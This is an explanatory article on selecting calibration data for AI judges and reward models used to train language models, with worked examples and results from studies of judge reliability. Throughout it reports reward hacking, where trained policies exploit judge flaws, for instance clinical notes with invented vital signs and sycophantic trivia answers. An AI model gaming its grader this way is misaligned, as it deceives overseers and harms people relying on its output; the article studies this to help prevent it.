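# Choosing calibration data for judges used to optimise language model policies

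## The judge, the policy and the labels to be bought

Most language models go through a late stage of training in which an automatic grader, called a judge, scores their outputs and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The judge may be a second language model prompted to give scores, or a reward model, which is a network trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Judges cost less than experts but make more mistakes. Developers can rarely afford to have experts grade more than a small sample of outputs, so they have to choose which ones to include.

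Suppose a hospital has a model that drafts clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, and a judge that scores each draft for completeness. The hospital wants to train the model on those scores. It can pay physicians to review a few notes first and use their reviews to correct the judge, but it has to choose which notes they review. Training will change what the model writes, so if the physicians review a random sample of its current notes, which is the natural choice, the judge may end up scoring notes quite unlike the ones they saw.

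Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, who ran a version of this case with a stronger language model in the physicians' place, set out the procedure in three steps:

1. Choose a query distribution ρ, that is, a source of outputs. Draw n outputs from it and obtain a reference label h for each. The reference label is the expensive score that counts as the truth, such as an expert's rating or an answer key.
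2. Use the labels to recalibrate the judge j, so that its scores agree better with the reference labels. The result is a recalibrated judge r.
3. Train the model against r.

They leave the second step open. Someone might rewrite the judge's instructions, refit its numerical scale, or overwrite its score on each labelled output. But they do specify that all the labels are collected before the final training run. The more familiar routine in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a loop, with fresh human judgements collected on the latest model and the reward model retrained between rounds. Each round requires another batch of labels and another training run.

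### Training with a penalty for drift

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The base model, π, is the policy before any training against the judge, even if it has already been trained to follow instructions.

Training on the score alone would push the policy towards putting all its probability on whichever output the judge rates highest. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, warn that with an imperfect reward model the policy may then drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The usual remedy charges the policy for drifting. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy μ and the base model,

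KL(μ‖π) = average over outputs x drawn from μ of log[μ(x)/π(x)],

which is zero when nothing has changed. Lambert (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF, and notes that it bites hardest where the new policy puts a lot of probability on outputs to which the old one gave little.

For a reward r, training then looks for the policy μ that maximises

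(average of r over outputs of μ) − (1/β)·KL(μ‖π).

The number β is the optimisation pressure. A large β weakens the penalty and lets the policy move far from its starting point. Much of the literature, including Lambert's book, instead uses β for the weight of the penalty, so a large β there keeps the policy close to its starting point.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(x) = π(x)·exp(βr(x)) / Z,

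where Z is the sum of π(y)·exp(βr(y)) over all outputs y and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(μ‖π_r). The first term does not depend on μ. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when μ equals π_r. So the ideal trained policy is the base model with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential in its reward, and for any two outputs a and b

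π_r(a)/π_r(b) = [π(a)/π(b)]·exp(β(r(a) − r(b))).

Only differences in reward matter. This suits reward models because, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons between answers can identify rewards only relative to one another.

Suppose that for a given consultation the hospital's model can write only two notes. One is faithful to the transcript and has probability 0.97. The other includes invented vital signs and has probability 0.03. The judge favours notes with a full set of vital signs, so it gives the second note 1 and the first 0. The physicians would give the second note −1 and the first 0. The formula then gives the following probabilities for the second note.

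| Optimisation pressure β | Trained on the judge's score | Trained on the physicians' score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 62.8% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 0.001% |

At β = 4, the average judge score has risen from 0.03 to 0.63, and the average physician score has fallen from −0.03 to −0.63. This is reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises while the reference score fails to rise with it or, as here, falls. Before training, the average judge and physician scores differed by 0.06 points, so the judge looked decent. After training they differ by 1.26 points, although the judge has not changed.

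Making the bad note thirty times rarer only about doubles the pressure needed to make it as likely as the other note. At its starting frequency of 3%, the two become equally likely when β times the score gap reaches log(0.97/0.03), about 3.5. If it started at one in a thousand, the threshold would be 6.9.

A similar calculation on a real model shows the same effect, though less extreme. Dandapanthula and colleagues took a language model that answers trivia questions after the user has stated a wrong belief, restricted it to two possible answers, and paired it with a judge whose prompt rewards agreement with the user. Applying the exponential formula with that judge's scores at β = 4 raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

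Both calculations skip the training itself, which only approximates the formula. A real run stops after a finite number of steps, and it must sample a bad output at least once before it can directly reinforce it. The formula, by contrast, inflates the probability of every overrated output that has a nonzero chance of appearing. Some runs also drop the KL penalty, as Wang (2026) did in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* when training small models on school mathematics for 150 to 250 steps. The formula is therefore a better guide to which outputs training favours than to how far a given run will go.

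### What a calibrated judge can still get wrong

Suppose the judge's score is meant as the probability that an output is good. The judge is calibrated if 90% of the outputs it scores at 0.9 are good, and likewise at every other score. To measure miscalibration, one can sort the outputs into bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of good outputs. Expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a good output and 0 otherwise. It also penalises a judge that is calibrated but uninformative, such as one that scores every output at the overall share of good outputs.

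Ranking accuracy is separate from calibration. Its usual measure is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Stretching or shifting all the scores can fix calibration without changing the AUC.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts, and it requires a threshold for acceptance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses its complement, specificity, which one can estimate from outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Wang set the threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers before training. On the smallest model's answers before training, the strongest judge in that study had an AUC of 0.885 and a false positive rate of 16.1%. If a model gets only one question in four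 right, and the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 16.1% of wrong ones, more than a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. The same judge accepted, with a score of 0.82, an answer from a larger model some way into training that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31.

None of these averages reveals much about a rare group. In the hospital example, the judge might give 1,000 notes a score of exactly 0.90. Of these, 970 are ordinary notes, and 900 of those are acceptable. The other 30 contain invented vital signs, and none is acceptable. Since 900 of the 1,000 notes are acceptable, the judge's calibration error at this score is zero, even though it is wrong by 0.90 on each of the 30 notes. Its Brier score is 0.090, while a judge that could tell the two groups apart would reach 0.065, but the Brier score does not show where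 the loss comes from.

The AUC has the same limitation. A judge could rank every note correctly, except that it puts the 3% with invented vital signs above everything else. If a quarter of all notes are bad, its AUC is 0.88, about the same as that of Wang's strongest judge. Another judge could have the same AUC because it makes many small confusions between similar notes. Training against these two judges would have very different results, since the exponential formula rewards the outputs at the very top of the ranking.

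Errors that cancel in this way also turn up in measured data. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at answers to computer-security questions to which a predictor of correctness had assigned 70–80% confidence. The average confidence, 76.1%, was close to the accuracy, 74.7%. They split the answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups, but accuracy was 50.0% where the model had considered several answers and 90.6% for the rest.

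One response is to require calibration within every group on a list, which is called multicalibration. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the familiar biases of language-model judges, which favour longer answers, the answer in first position, or answers from the judge's own model family, as calibration errors within identifiable groups. The paper also proves that overall calibration cannot rule out such errors. For a group of any size up to half the outputs, a judge that always answers 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be wrong by 0.5 on the whole group, the largest error possible with that score.

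The notes with invented vital signs are a group of this kind, and the hospital may not even know the group exists until a physician reads one of them. Every measure in this family is also an average over a particular set of outputs, so a calibration error of 2% describes the judge only on that set. Training a policy against the judge replaces the set with new outputs, on which the error may be different.

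### Two meanings of "on-policy"

Papers on this subject often say that labels should, or should not, come from "on-policy" outputs, but they use the term differently. Lambert gives two meanings. In reinforcement learning, on-policy data comes from the agent in its current state, so older data is no longer on-policy after each update. In work on preference training, the term has broadened to include outputs from the same edition of the model, such as an instruction-tuned checkpoint before preference training. Lambert also describes an even looser practice from late 2024, in which a preference dataset needed only some completions from the model in question, mixed with completions from a larger pool of models.

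"On-policy" can refer to samples from the base model or from the current policy, and confusing the two can reverse the apparent meaning of a result. When Dandapanthula and colleagues write that on-policy sampling fails if the judge's errors are rare, they mean samples drawn from the base model before training. Another paper might report that on-policy labels keep a judge accurate, where the labels are for samples from the policy at step 500. These findings are compatible. The two kinds of sample are identical at the first step of training and diverge as the policy changes. Calling them base-model samples and current-policy samples avoids the confusion.

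### Where the outputs can come from

The hospital has five main options for which notes to send to its physicians. They differ first in what must exist before anyone can draw a sample.

- Base-model samples need only the model as it is now.
- Samples from the judge-optimised model, π_j, need a preliminary training run against the uncorrected judge. The hospital would train a copy of its model, have physicians read what the copy writes, and then start the real training again from the base model.
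- Envelope sampling, the proposal of Dandapanthula and colleagues, draws from the judge-optimised model too but reweights the draws towards outputs which that model treats as rare.
- Other models' outputs may already be on file, sometimes with labels attached. In the preference-training usage these are "off-policy".
- Current-policy samples become available only as training proceeds, so the physicians have to be on hand during the run, and the hospital must hold back part of its budget for them.

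A single calibration can mix these sources. Before training against the judge began, Wang sampled two answers to each of 1,000 problems from each of two policies, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion. Wang then fitted one two-parameter correction per judge on all of these answers, so for each policy, half of the labelled answers came from its own base model and half came from the other model.

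## Testing whether a calibration carries over to another model's outputs

A shared correction like Wang's is safe only if a given score means the same thing for both models. The same condition applies when a developer wants to reuse labels from one model's outputs to calibrate a judge on another's.

Suppose the hospital has recalibrated its judge using its physicians' reviews of 300 notes from its old model, and now wants to score a new model. Two things could spoil the recalibration. The prompts might change, for instance because the hospital has started recording paediatric consultations. Or the consultations might stay the same while the notes change. If the new model writes longer notes and the judge overrates long notes, a score of 0.8 that used to mean an 80% chance of an acceptable note might now mean 60%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calls the first problem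 distribution shift and the second transport failure.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied the first problem. They recalibrated 13 judges on one task and applied the result to another, using eight tasks that ranged from school mathematics to summarisation, to test whether the gap in the answering model's accuracy between two tasks could predict a failed transfer. The gap was a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.25 and a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when they repeated the study with a second answering model.

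They also prove that unlabelled outputs cannot show whether a calibration carries over. Two situations can have identical prompts, outputs and scores but different labels. Without further assumptions, any recalibration that uses no labels from the new situation will have a calibration error of at least 0.25 in one of them. The proof applies to a change of model as well as a change of task, so the hospital will have to label some of the new model's notes.

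### The mean-residual test

Landesberg and Narayan propose a test that needs only a small sample:

1. Recalibrate the judge on labelled outputs from the base model, giving r.
2. Draw a random sample of the new policy's outputs and obtain a reference label h for each.
3. Compute the residual, h − r, for each output, and use a t-test to check whether the average residual differs from zero.
4. If it does, recalibrate with labels from the new policy, or decline to report an absolute score for it.

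The test works because the average residual equals the policy's true average score minus its average recalibrated score. If the average residual is −0.1, the recalibrated judge overstates the policy's average score by 0.1.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference labels. Both gave scores from 0 to 100, which were then rescaled to between 0 and 1. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The other four policies were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with an unusual system prompt, the same model with instructions to confuse and mislead the user, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B.

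They varied the label budget from 5% of the prompts to all of them, and ran the residual test with labels on 25%. Three of the four new policies passed. The misleading one failed, with a mean residual of −0.31. It still ranked last, so they kept the ranking and refused only its absolute score. Recalibration mattered more for absolute scores than for rankings in general. Averaged over all the budgets and sample sizes, it raised the share of policy pairs in the right order from 91% to 94%, but it cut the typical error in a policy's score from 0.083 to about 0.025. (The error figures leave out the misleading policy.)

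A policy that sets out to mislead is an easy case, so a second experiment, on short programming problems, is more informative. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the reference label was whether a program passed its unit tests. Landesberg and Narayan recalibrated the judge on programs by GPT-4o, 87.4% of which passed. Programs that GPT-4o wrote when prompted in two other ways then passed the residual test. Deliberately buggy programs failed it, with a mean residual of −0.280, and so did GPT-4o mini's own programs, with a mean of −0.065. They attribute this last failure to the judge grading its own work.

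The difference in pass rates may be a simpler explanation. GPT-4o mini's programs passed their unit tests 80.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the base model's. After recalibration on the base model, a judge that could not tell correct programs from incorrect ones would give every program 0.874. Its mean residual on GPT-4o mini's programs would then be −0.065, the same as the measured value. The real judge was not much better, with a reported score of 0.05 for separating correct from incorrect code, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two policies that passed the test had pass rates of 87.2% and 87.4%, close enough to the base model's that the uninformative judge would have passed with them too.

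### Correcting for the judge's error rates

A recalibration that turns a score into a chance of being correct depends on the old model's accuracy. If the new model's accuracy differs, the recalibration can fail even if the judge treats correct and wrong outputs as it did before. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* avoids this problem with an older correction from epidemiology, which it applies to judges that accept or reject each output.

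Let q1 be the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and q0 its specificity, the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. If a fraction θ of the model's outputs are correct, the judge accepts a fraction

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1).

With q1 = 0.9, q0 = 0.7 and a true accuracy of 0.5, the judge accepts 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 of the outputs. The correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5, which matches the true accuracy.

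If a new model has an accuracy of 0.8 and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge accepts 78% of its outputs, and the correction returns 0.8. Recalibrating by score wrongly gives 0.61, because it assumes that 75% of accepted outputs and 12.5% of rejected ones are correct, as they were for the old model.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same weakness in their own method. Using pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, they varied the first answer's win rate from 30% to 70% in the calibration set, while it stayed at about 50% in the test set. Their estimates were off by as much as 0.14 in either direction, while the error-rate correction stayed within 0.007 on average. When the two sets matched, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032, because it uses the whole score rather than just a verdict.

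The error-rate correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an output is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* acknowledges that length, style or the type of prompt could violate this assumption. Suppose the new model is right half the time, like the old one, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5 while its sensitivity stays at 0.9. The judge now accepts 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 of the outputs. The correction, still using the old rates, returns 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, so the new model appears to be 17 points better than the old one even though they are equally accurate.

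There is good evidence that specificity falls in this way. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to answer more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning and to grade the answers. When the answering model was stronger, the graders caught substantially fewer of its wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of its right ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern in hard mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at spotting errors by Sonnet, the weakest of the three, than errors by the other two.

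A theoretical paper, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), concludes that developers should use errors from the model a judge will grade, not synthetic errors or another model's, to measure how often the judge accepts errors. Statistical methods do not yet account for such differences. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) lists error rates that vary from input to input as a direction for future work.

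### One calibration set for two models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the effect of reusing a judge's error rates from one model on another. Qwen 2.5 7B represented an existing model with labelled outputs, and Gemma 3 12B represented a new model with none. Both answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

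The table gives estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy.

| Subject | Judge | True accuracy | Share the judge accepted | Corrected with Qwen's labels | Corrected with Gemma 3's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.738 | 0.776 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.690 | 0.739 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.766 | 0.699 | 0.244 | 0.575 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.766 | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0.570 |

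In all four cases, correcting with Qwen's labels gave a worse estimate than leaving the judge's verdicts alone.

Fiedler derives a formula for the error. Write Δq1 and Δq0 for the new model's sensitivity and specificity minus the old model's, and J for q0 + q1 − 1 on the old model, a quantity known as Youden's J. With plenty of labels, the correction is off by

[θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0]/J,

where θ is the new model's true accuracy. In the example with convincing wrong answers, this is 0.5 × 0.2/0.6, or 0.17. Dividing by J makes any mismatch worse when the judge is weak.

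For biology with Mistral Large, the formula gives an error of about −0.46, most of the −0.52 that Fiedler observed. The main cause was a difference in sensitivity. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Since the judge never saw the final answers, some of that difference may come from how fully each model stated its conclusion. The error ran in the opposite direction to the one in the example, and the correction made the new model look far worse than it was. A developer therefore cannot assume that reused labels will make a newer model look better than it is.

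In biology, the correction worked poorly even with a model's own labels, because both judges were too weak on the subject. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimate of Qwen's accuracy from its own labels was 0.577, but the true value was 0.718. With Gemma 3's own labels, the confidence interval ran from 0 to 1.

Comparisons between the models fared worse still. When two models share the same error rates, q0 cancels out of the difference, and the corrected gap is simply

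(p for the new model − p for the old model)/J.

J is positive for any judge better than guessing, so this correction cannot change which model is ahead. If the judge favours the less accurate model, the correction increases that model's lead. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. Mistral Large's verdicts made Gemma 3 appear 12.7 points less accurate, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

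In mathematics, Gemma 3 and Qwen were practically tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points, but the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, and the interval again excluded a tie. J was 0.397 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.516 on Qwen's, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero, so checking J beforehand would not have revealed the problem. Fiedler notes that such an interval is necessary but not sufficient for reusing a calibration.

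The same number of labels gave better estimates when Fiedler split them between the models. Fiedler used prediction-powered inference, which takes the average label in a sample of a model's own outputs and adjusts it according to whether the judge scored that sample higher or lower than the rest. With Mistral Large, the method estimated that Gemma 3 was 0.9 points behind in mathematics, with an interval that included the true gap. In biology, it estimated a lead of 14.9 points, which was in the right direction but too large.

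### How many labels the test needs

The number of labels depends on the bias a developer wants to detect and on how much the residuals vary. For a test at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size δ, it is roughly

n = 7.85·σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. A value of 0.25 might suit graded scores and a fairly good judge. A value of 0.5 is about the worst case for a calibrated judge when labels are simply right or wrong.

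| Bias to detect | Labels needed if σ = 0.25 | Labels needed if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 13 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 197 |
| 0.05 | 197 | 785 |
| 0.02 | 1,227 | 4,906 |

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy. That is plenty for a policy like their misleading one, but it could easily miss a subtler failure. Detecting the bias of 0.065 on GPT-4o mini's programs, where σ was probably about 0.39, would take nearly 300 labels. With 100, the test would miss it about three times in five. These figures assume that the recalibrated judge has no sampling error. If it was recalibrated on a small sample, the test has to allow for that uncertainty. A developer who tests several policies also needs a stricter threshold for each.

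A change in specificity can be harder to find, because only wrong outputs reveal it. Detecting a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 takes about 44 wrong outputs, even if the developer knows the old specificity exactly. To get that many, the developer would have to label about 90 outputs from a model that is wrong half the time, or about 440 from one that is wrong a tenth of the time.

Labels may be more useful for recalibrating the judge on the new task than for testing whether an old calibration carries over. Afrin and Shihab built a stricter test, which rejects a recalibration only when the labels show with high confidence that its calibration error exceeds a set tolerance. Even with 1,024 labels, it had only a 13% chance of catching a failure. They did better by using 16 labels from the new task to refit a single number that stretches or compresses the judge's scores. This did harm in 9% of cases, compared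 with 34% for a two-number recalibration carried over from the old task. Each task had only 40 questions, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

A developer who only wants to estimate the new model's average quality might not need the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested whether a fixed number of human labels on Chatbot Arena gave a more precise estimate when used to correct a judge or when simply averaged. Averaging was more precise for all seven judges. A judge is worth using when labels from one model can be reused for many others, but in that case its error rates may not carry over.

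### Why a pass does not clear the judge for training

All these methods aim to get a model's average score right. Training relies on something else, the differences between the scores of individual outputs.

The judge in the earlier example of 1,000 notes would pass the test, because it overrates the notes with invented vital signs and underrates the rest by just enough to cancel. Landesberg and Narayan say that their test is necessary but not sufficient, and they suggest a stronger version that checks the mean residual separately within each tenth of the scores. That version would catch errors that cancel between high and low scores, but it would not help here because all 1,000 notes have the same score.

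A correction can pass the test and still have no effect on training. For the hospital model that can write only two notes, subtracting 0.06 from every judge score brings the mean residual before training to exactly zero. But the difference between the two scores stays the same, so the subtraction does not change the trained policy. After training at β = 4, the mean residual is −1.20. The error-rate correction does not help either, because it adjusts the reported accuracy without changing the score of any individual output.

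Once training changed what the model writes, the hospital would have to label new notes to find out whether the judge still passes.

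## What training does to a calibration that stays fixed

On some tasks, reference labels are easy enough to obtain for every output that researchers can check a judge's scores throughout a training run. Several teams have prepared a judge once, frozen it, optimised a policy against it and compared its scores with the reference labels during training. One judge ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, while another's average scores stayed within 0.06 of the truth throughout.

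### From the 2022 scaling laws to frozen judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured an effect that researchers had often noticed, in which a policy gets worse past a certain point while its reward keeps rising. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply reference labels for pairs of outputs from the starting policy. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. When they optimised policies against the smaller models, the reward kept climbing, but the large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose and then fell.

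Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. In reinforcement learning, the results fitted

gold score = d·(a − b·log d),

which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The coefficient a reflects how much the policy gains early on, and b reflects how quickly the gains wear off. Larger reward models had nearly the same a but a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The size of the policy mattered little: with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the start.

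Adding a KL penalty left the gold score about the same at any given distance from the initial policy, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute most of the fall in the gold score to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained where longer answers are always better may go on rewarding length after extra length stops helping. If the reward were just the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the reward but would never fall.

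Calibration on the starting outputs can correct for the noise. The exponential formula for the ideal trained policy multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same score by the same factor. So for a single prompt, if outputs scored at 0.8 were good 80% of the time before training, they still are afterwards. But a few hundred labels are too few to calibrate the scores that the starting outputs rarely reach, and real training changes the policy in ways that the formula leaves out. A calibration averaged over many prompts can also become wrong, because after training more of the high-scoring outputs come from prompts on which high scores used to be rare. If those are the hard prompts, a high score is now more likely to be a mistake.

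Later work has clarified how much extra labels help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Letting the policy drift much beyond K = log M therefore gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Their measurements followed the predicted dependence on M closely. The returns are poor, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Their theory also assumes that whoever picks the pairs to compare knows nothing about their quality, so it does not limit what a better choice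 of outputs could achieve.

The same pattern appears with language models as judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned judges of up to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 labelled examples. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the policies' rewards rose but their gold scores eventually fell, and adding a KL penalty did not help. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In their ordinary single-player runs, accuracy peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising. With an even weaker judge, this happened faster.

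### Small judges on school mathematics

Wang calibrated each judge with a two-parameter fit to the answers the policies gave before training, and kept that fit fixed throughout training. The hospital would get the same kind of calibration by labelling its current model's notes.

After brief training on worked solutions, the two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, scored each solution without access to the correct answer. Wang trained 12 pairings of policy and judge in 42 runs, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem (here eight) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

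The false positive rate rose in all 12 pairings, from 0.16–0.56 before training to 0.47–0.99 by steps 101–150. The table shows seven of the pairings, with acceptance and accuracy measured on the held-out problems.

| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | False positive rate, before → steps 101–150 | Share accepted, step 0 → 150 | Accuracy, step 0 → 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
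| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |

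A rising false positive rate does not prove that a calibration has failed. Suppose a judge scores half of a policy's answers 0.9 and half 0.1, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. Accuracy is 50%, and if the judge accepts only the answers scored 0.9, its false positive rate is 0.1. If training moves 90% of the answers to the higher score and the calibration holds, accuracy rises to 82%. The false positive rate also rises, to 0.5, because half of the remaining wrong answers now have the higher score.

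In Wang's experiments, average accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04 during training for any pairing of judge and policy. With the Qwen 3B judge and the smaller policy, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so at most 27% of the answers accepted at step 150 could have been correct.

Accuracy on the training samples looked better, rising for a while in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 0.23 to 0.47. Wang checked four of these at step 50 and found that the policies had mostly become less random. They more often sampled the answer they would already have given by choosing the most likely next token each time, and the accuracy of that answer had hardly changed.

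The accepted wrong answers were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent prose, so a filter for strange-looking text would have missed them. Wang and a language-model assistant read 220 of them. The first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread question in 28.

Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC before training tended to be hacked less by steps 101–150 (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But AUC was far from a complete predictor. The Qwen 3B and Llama 8B judges had almost the same AUC on the smaller policy's answers, yet their false positive rates ended up ten percentage points apart.

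Wang also ran a control in which the answer key supplied the reward and everything else stayed the same. After 150 steps, the larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems had risen by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve may have had more to do with the training recipe. Its collapses were not due to the recipe alone, because its accuracy at step 150 was 0.32 with the answer key but fell below 0.10 with two of the judges.

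The control had only two runs per policy and compared judges with the truth. No run used a judge calibrated on different answers, so the study does not show whether other labels would have helped.

### A 27B judge that stayed close to the truth

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) got a much better result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They work for FuturixAI, which built their judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a specially trained output layer. The judge returns a probability that an answer is correct, without writing anything. The researchers averaged this probability over both orders of the options and fitted two calibration parameters to 1,024 labelled answers to competition problems. Four other models wrote the answers: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

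They then froze the judge and used it to train Qwen3 1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. They checked all 25,600 of the policy's samples against the answer key, but did not use the key in training. The judge's expected calibration error on these samples was 0.074. It was slightly too harsh throughout, with an average reward between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a held-out set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key instead gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

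The comparison judge used the same Qwen model, prompt and calibration answers, but gave its verdict through ordinary next-token probabilities. Its calibration error was 0.141, nearly twice that of the first judge. Its average reward still stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the truth, and its policy reached 75.5%. The 1.3-point difference between the two policies is within the noise. Since the policy did not hack this judge either, despite its much worse calibration, good calibration is unlikely to explain why the first judge was not hacked.

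These results come from one run per reward, with one small policy. They also come from the company whose product did best, although the judge is publicly available for others to test.

The judge did worse on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had originally solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The reward in this run also included partial credit for sound steps. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, instead of the 1 and 0 they would have earned with the answer key. The policy still improved on MATH500, reaching 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from the answer key.

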